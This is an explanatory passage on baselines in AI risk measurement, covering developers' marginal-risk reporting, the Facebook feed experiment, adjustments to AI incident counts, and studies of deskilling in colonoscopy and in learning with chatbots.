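| Fourth | 1,464 | 10% | 46% |

All four models pass if the regulator compares each with the one before, but only the first passes if it compares them all with a world without AI.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use. A "pre-AI" baseline might include only the technology of 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the riskiest models already available. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that some developers compare their models with human performance and others with competitors' models or their own previous ones. They warn of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises undetected. European transport regulation also uses existing systems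 as a baseline, but it requires new ones to be at least as safe, so small increases in risk can't accumulate.

The best defence of the post-AI baseline is that it fits the decision a single company faces. If an equally capable model is already available, withholding a new one may prevent very little harm, just as cancelling one data centre would not have lowered the price of electricity capacity. A regulator that can restrict every company faces a different decision and needs the pre-AI baseline.

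Even for a single company, the defence works only under certain conditions. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of AI companies' policies, points out that some risks grow with the number of users. If a second company releases a chatbot that gives bad health advice, more people may receive bad advice. If one company weakens its safeguards, that could also lead many others to do the same. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that developers can quickly withdraw a closed model but not an open one. An open release therefore changes the baseline for every later model.

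### The Facebook feed experiment

A comparison condition can also change during an experiment. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of removing the algorithms that rank social media posts, which are an older kind of AI. For three months around the 2020 US presidential election, they gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users saw more content from untrustworthy sources than users with the ordinary feed did, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. This result doesn't establish that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation, because the ordinary feed may have changed during the experiment.

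But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. An invented example shows how these changes could reverse the result.

| | Untrustworthy posts, ranked feed | Untrustworthy posts, newest-first feed | Apparent effect of ranking |
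|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary algorithm | 8% | 6% | +2 points |
| Emergency algorithm | 4% | 6% | −2 points |

Researchers who ran the experiment only during the emergency would correctly find that ranking reduced misinformation, but they would be wrong to assume that it did so in normal times.

*Science*, which published the original study, printed the critique with a reply from the study's authors. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had publicly announced changes to its algorithm but that the researchers had not discussed them much. The random assignment is still valid, so the study can show what the algorithm did during those months, but the emergency changes weaken any claim about Facebook's usual algorithm. The finding on attitudes has the same limitation, because an algorithm that spread more misinformation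 might have had a larger effect on attitudes.

The critics also worry that companies may know when researchers are studying them. In an account by University College Dublin, they note that researchers have to register such studies in advance, while platforms don't have to announce significant changes to their algorithms. A company could therefore improve its algorithm during a study, and that risk matters even without proof that Facebook did so.

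Researchers can reduce that risk by working independently. Tech Policy Press' *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?* describes a later study that did not need a platform's cooperation and found that changing the order of posts affected people's political attitudes. A company can't adjust its algorithm to suit an experiment it doesn't know about, although it may still change the algorithm for other reasons.

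Both kinds of study can miss spillover. When only a few people switch to a newest-first feed, their friends still write posts that suit the ranking algorithm. If everyone switched, people might write different posts, and the amount of misinformation could change in ways that neither kind of study would detect.

### Why incident counts need adjusting

Public databases list a growing number of incidents in which AI did harm, including cases of misinformation. But Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that these counts combine three things:

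reported incidents = amount of AI use × harms per use × share of harms reported

Suppose a database lists 100 harmful AI-made election fakes in one year and 300 the next. If people made twice as many AI fakes, and the share of harmful ones covered in the news rose from 20 to 30 percent, those two changes explain the whole increase (2 × 1.5 = 3), and the average fake became no more harmful. If the number of fakes doubled but the share covered stayed the same, harm per fake rose by 50 percent.

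Media attention is hard to adjust for because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. The databases rely on news stories, so they favour dramatic events reported in English over gradual or widespread harms. A forged video of a president is likely to appear in them, while thousands of slightly wrong answers about voting rules may not.

Even the number of harms in a database can be unclear. Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. One database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some of the 2025 entries described many cases, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users, so the researchers estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 harms that year. Entries rose sixfold, while estimated harms rose at least five-thousandfold. Much of the increase in estimated harms may reflect what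 OpenAI chose to publish rather than a change in how its chatbot behaved.

Mengesha and colleagues estimate trends in use and in harm per use separately. They call the trend "mitigating" when use is growing and harm per use is falling. The label is useful for judging whether safeguards are working, but total harm may still be rising. If use grows tenfold and harm per use halves, total harm rises fivefold.

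Researchers should adjust for how much AI is used when asking whether each use is becoming more dangerous, but not when asking how much misinformation AI has caused, because wider use is one way AI causes it.

Neither calculation provides a baseline without AI. If forgers replace Photoshop with an image generator and make the same number of fakes, the count of AI incidents rises while the total stays the same. A database that recorded fakes of every kind, along with how many people saw them, would reveal that substitution.

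## Testing whether AI causes loss of skill

Loss of skill is even harder to record than misinformation, because it may not show while the AI is available. A doctor who relies on software to mark suspicious growths may perform as well as ever until the software is unavailable. Researchers therefore have to test people without AI, then compare the results with an estimate of how well they would have done if they had never used it.

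### Three claims that need different baselines

The claim that AI causes loss of skill can mean that experts lose their skills, that learners never acquire them, or that people do worse only when the AI is taken away.

Suppose an experienced proofreader catches 70 percent of errors on her own. After a year of working with AI, she catches 85 percent with it and 62 percent without it. If she would still have caught 70 percent after a year of working alone, she has lost 8 points of skill. The 23-point gap between her scores with and without AI overstates this loss because 15 of those points come from the AI's help.

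A trainee's earlier score is a poor baseline because trainees usually improve. If a trainee goes from 20 to 50 percent over a year with AI, while similar trainees without it reach 60, AI has left him 10 points below where he would have been, even though his score rose. The baseline has to be learners who had the same teaching and practice but did not use AI.

The proofreader may also have lost only the habit of looking carefully, not the skill. If she stops using the AI and catches 70 percent of errors again within two weeks, she had kept the skill. To find out, researchers have to keep testing her without the AI and compare her results with those from before she started using it.

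People can also do worse without AI even if they have lost no skill. In the Argentine experiment described earlier, most of the gap between more and less educated people returned when they worked without the assistant, but this doesn't show that anyone was less able than before. Students' marks are similarly ambiguous. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than in supervised exams where they couldn't, but notes that assignments and exams also differ in format, stakes and timing.

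### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in November and December 2021. The software marked possible growths on the doctor's screen. It switched on or off automatically by date, so doctors had its help on some days and not others.

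The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in roughly the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after AI was introduced, to give doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Procedures | Found at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
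|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age, sex and symptoms made almost no difference. The average number of advanced adenomas found per procedure did not change.

The last row of the table supports opposite conclusions about the software, depending on the baseline. The share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas was 2.9 percentage points higher with AI than without it in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI for this reason. If doctors in a trial use AI for some patients and become less careful with the rest, the unaided procedures are no longer a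 fair baseline, because the effects of AI have spilled over into the comparison group.

Alternatively, something other than AI may have lowered both rates. Counting procedures with and without AI, doctors found adenomas in 24.0 percent of patients after it was introduced, down from 28.4 percent before. If AI caused that fall, introducing it made detection worse overall, even though doctors used it for more than half the patients.

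### What else changed that winter

The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so any other change over those months could look like a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, lists time trends, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations.

On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres examine more patients who were on their waiting lists for other reasons. The number of these diagnostic procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain, says that the heavier workload, rather than AI, could have lowered detection.

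Doctors may not have been much busier, though, because the count leaves out the screening patients they no longer saw. The change in patients is a more serious problem. People who had been on a waiting list may have been less likely to have adenomas than those the centres saw in the autumn. Patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, and adenomas are much more common in older people. The researchers adjusted for whether patients were over 60, but they could not fully adjust for the change because they did not know why 37 percent of patients had been referred.

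The fall was also very uneven:

| Centre | Before AI | After, with AI off | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which a centre returns to normal after a few unusually good months due to luck. Luck could explain why rates fell more at some centres than others, but it less convincingly explains why they fell at all four.

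In their defence, the researchers note that the later patients included more men and more people under sedation, both of which would normally raise detection. They also argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for other reasons. In an interview published by The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk said that the drop across several centres and most of the doctors "points to a genuine change in behavior". But a national change, such as the suspension of screening, would also have affected all four centres.

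That December, the journal printed three letters about the study, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleague Yuichi Mori were more cautious than they had been earlier. They called the study hypothesis-generating and said that trials were needed to determine whether the effect was genuine.

### Later colonoscopy studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested doctors after they had stopped using AI. The 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

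| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided performance changed significantly. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23 percent, so the trial can't rule out a loss almost as large as the one in Poland. It also didn't count small polyps, which a less careful doctor might miss first.

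The result for inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret. On average, their procedures in the last phase came 17 months after those in the first. If they would have improved over that time without AI, a lack of improvement is a loss. Pedersen and colleagues recognise this problem, but the trial had no group of trainees who never used AI, so it could not show how much improvement to expect.

The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear after doctors stop using AI, as with the proofreader who had lost only a habit.

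*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study, makes that explanation less convincing. Half of the hospital's examination rooms had AI, so unaided procedures continued alongside aided ones, as in Poland. Among 4,712 matched patients over three years, detection without AI did not decline. However, doctors may have improved with practice over that time, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

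American data supply the comparison group that the Polish study lacked, but only for performance with AI available. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies for military veterans. Detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at 42 facilities that received AI and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at 97 that did not. The difference-in-differences is

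(54.9 − 50.7) − (51.1 − 51.8) = 4.9 percentage points

The comparison sites didn't have the devices, so this gain can't be due to doctors there losing skill through using them. The gain also makes it less likely that AI caused the overall fall in Poland, though the software and the patients were different.

### Experiments on learning

Researchers can randomly assign which learners practise with AI, which removes selection bias. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment ran in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, and its four 90-minute sessions covered about 15 percent of the semester's mathematics.

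All the students worked on practice problems with their textbooks and notes. One group also had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Another had a version with instructions, written with teachers' input, meant to protect learning. Everyone then took an exam in the same session, without AI, books or notes. The table gives each group's marks relative to students who had no AI.

| | Practice problems | Exam without AI |
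|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot with safeguards | 127% higher | No significant difference |

If students without AI averaged 60 marks in the exam, those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot would have averaged about 50. Many had asked it for solutions and copied them. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that students in this group did not realise they had learned less. The safeguards largely removed the harm, but students who used the chatbot with safeguards still learned no more than those without AI, even though they did more than twice as well in practice.

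*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar loss among 52 programmers learning Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. All could search the web, and a randomly chosen half could also use a GPT-4o-based assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, which supported the research. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 marks out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. By either measure, the AI group scored about a quarter lower, and it was not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had typically run into three errors during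 the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, so they had more practice fixing them.

The loss depended on how people used the assistant. Twelve participants asked it about concepts or had it explain its code, and their groups averaged 65 to 86 percent on the quiz. Another twelve relied on it to write or fix their code, and their groups averaged 24 to 39 percent. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious ones might have learned more anyway. The Turkish experiment is better evidence that safeguards help, because it assigned them at random.

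Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies show how fragile such experiments can be. In a pilot with 20 people, the loss was 1.7 standard deviations, more than twice the 0.74 in the main study. Two earlier pilots failed because 35 percent and then about 25 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. If a quarter of the comparison group uses AI and loses 17 points as a result, the group's average drops by about 4 points and the measured effect shrinks from 17 points to 13. As more people use AI routinely, it will become harder to keep comparison groups from using it.

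Both experiments also tested people right after they had practised, so they show that people learned less from a session with AI, but not whether they later caught up or fell further behind. Shen and Tamkin did not compare AI with human help either. A junior programmer who gets the answer from a colleague may learn just as little, in which case replacing the colleague with AI would cause no loss of skill.

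The longest follow-up is *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), which tracked 26,811 students in China in grades 7 to 12 over 30 months. It used difference-in-differences to compare students who took up AI at different times. Homework scores rose by 18 percent and homework took 30 percent less time, but monthly exam scores fell by 20 percent within six months. High-school and college entrance exam scores fell by 18 and 24 percent, respectively, and the full loss took about two years to appear.

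The pattern of better homework and worse exams matches the Turkish result and covers a much longer period. But these students did not start using AI at random times. A student who is losing interest in school may start using a chatbot to get through homework, in which case his exam scores would have fallen even without the chatbot.

### Test scores were already falling

National test scores cannot easily show whether AI has reduced learning, because many were falling before chatbots were available. In PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, Finland's average mathematics score fell from 548 in 2006 to 507 in 2018. The average across OECD countries then dropped by about 15 points, a record, between 2018 and 2022, and almost all students took the 2022 test before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

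Adults' scores were weak too. When the OECD repeated its Survey of Adult Skills in 2022 and 2023, about a decade after the first round, literacy had improved significantly only in Denmark and Finland. Some of the interviews took place after ChatGPT's release, but a few months of chatbot use could hardly explain a decade of stagnation or decline.

The choice of start date therefore matters a great deal. On the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the main national test in the United States, eighth-graders' average reading score was 268 in 2013, 263 in 2019, 260 in early 2022 and 258 in early 2024.

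| Assumption about 2024 without AI | Score without AI | Apparent effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in 2019 | 263 | −5 |
| Same as in 2022 | 260 | −2 |
| The 2013–2019 decline continued | 259 | −1 |

A comparison that starts in 2019 would attribute to AI both the effects of school closures and the decline that was already under way. Starting in 2022, after schools had reopened, may not remove the pandemic's effects, because the two groups of students experienced it at different ages. Those who took the test in 2024 were in fourth grade when schools closed, while those who took it in 2022 were in sixth. If losing school time at a younger age does more lasting damage to reading, scores would have fallen between 2022 and 2024 even without chatbots.

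Using 2022 as the baseline could also hide harm. If students would have recovered to 263 by 2024 without AI, its effect would be −5 points, not −2. Scores alone cannot show how much they would have recovered.

A rough calculation suggests that AI did not cause the whole fall after 2022. If a fifth of eighth-graders were using chatbots for schoolwork by early 2024 and nobody else was affected, users would need to have lost an average of 10 points to lower the national average by 2. That is twice the decline from 2013 to 2019, in little more than a year. A smaller effect on users is quite possible but would be very hard to detect in a national average.

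### Performance with AI or without it

All the evidence that AI causes loss of skill comes from testing people without AI. Whether this is the right test depends partly on how often they will have to work without it.

van de Sande and colleagues compare AI to calculators and autopilot. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, they argue, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps might take more care to see the whole lining of the bowel. A test without AI measures the skill she gave up but may miss what she gained. If patients will have the benefit of AI anyway, the relevant comparison is between how well doctors do with it and how well they would have done in a world without it. By that standard, AI helped the American veterans, even if their doctors' unaided skill declined.

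An academic commenting on the Polish study for the Science Media Centre summed up this view as "who cares if more cancer is identified", but added that a biased AI could make mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it.

How much unaided skill matters can be worked out from

overall detection = share of procedures with AI × detection with AI + share without AI × detection without AI

Suppose doctors who had never used AI would find adenomas in 28 percent of patients, while doctors who are used to working with AI find them in 33 percent of patients with it and 22 percent without it. If AI is available for nine in ten procedures, overall detection is 31.9 percent and patients are better off, but if it is available for only half, detection is 27.5 percent and they are slightly worse off. AI does more good than harm here if it is available for at least 55 percent of procedures.

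This calculation compares having AI with not having it, but doesn't account for the AI making mistakes. In the American study, AI did not improve the detection of sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can lead to cancer. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, in a letter printed alongside van de Sande and colleagues' letter, warn that doctors may start looking for the software's markings instead of for polyps. When the software misses a lesion, the patient depends on the doctor's own skill.

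A calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, so its user rarely has to check it. But Bastani and colleagues point out that people often can't tell in advance whether a chatbot will get a task right, so they have to check its work, which takes some of the skill they may have failed to learn. This is why the programmers' weakness at finding errors is worrying. The US Federal Aviation Administration has similarly recommended that pilots limit their use of autopilot so that they can still fly when it fails.

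van de Sande and colleagues accept much of this. They say that shifting skills becomes unsafe if hospitals do not preserve the ones that doctors need when AI is absent or misleading. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with the software off.

The assistants in the Turkish and programming experiments are far less capable than today's. When AI makes fewer mistakes, people need their own skills less often, so losing those skills may matter less. But Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use AI agents that complete whole tasks, because agents require less thought than chatbots. People who rarely see an AI fail also get little practice at noticing its mistakes.

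Unaided performance matters most for trainees. Children usually learn arithmetic before they rely on a calculator. An experienced doctor who has become less careful may recover with practice, but a trainee who has used AI from the start may have no earlier skill to recover. An editorial published with the American study warns that AI could hide such a gap until the trainee has to work without the tool.
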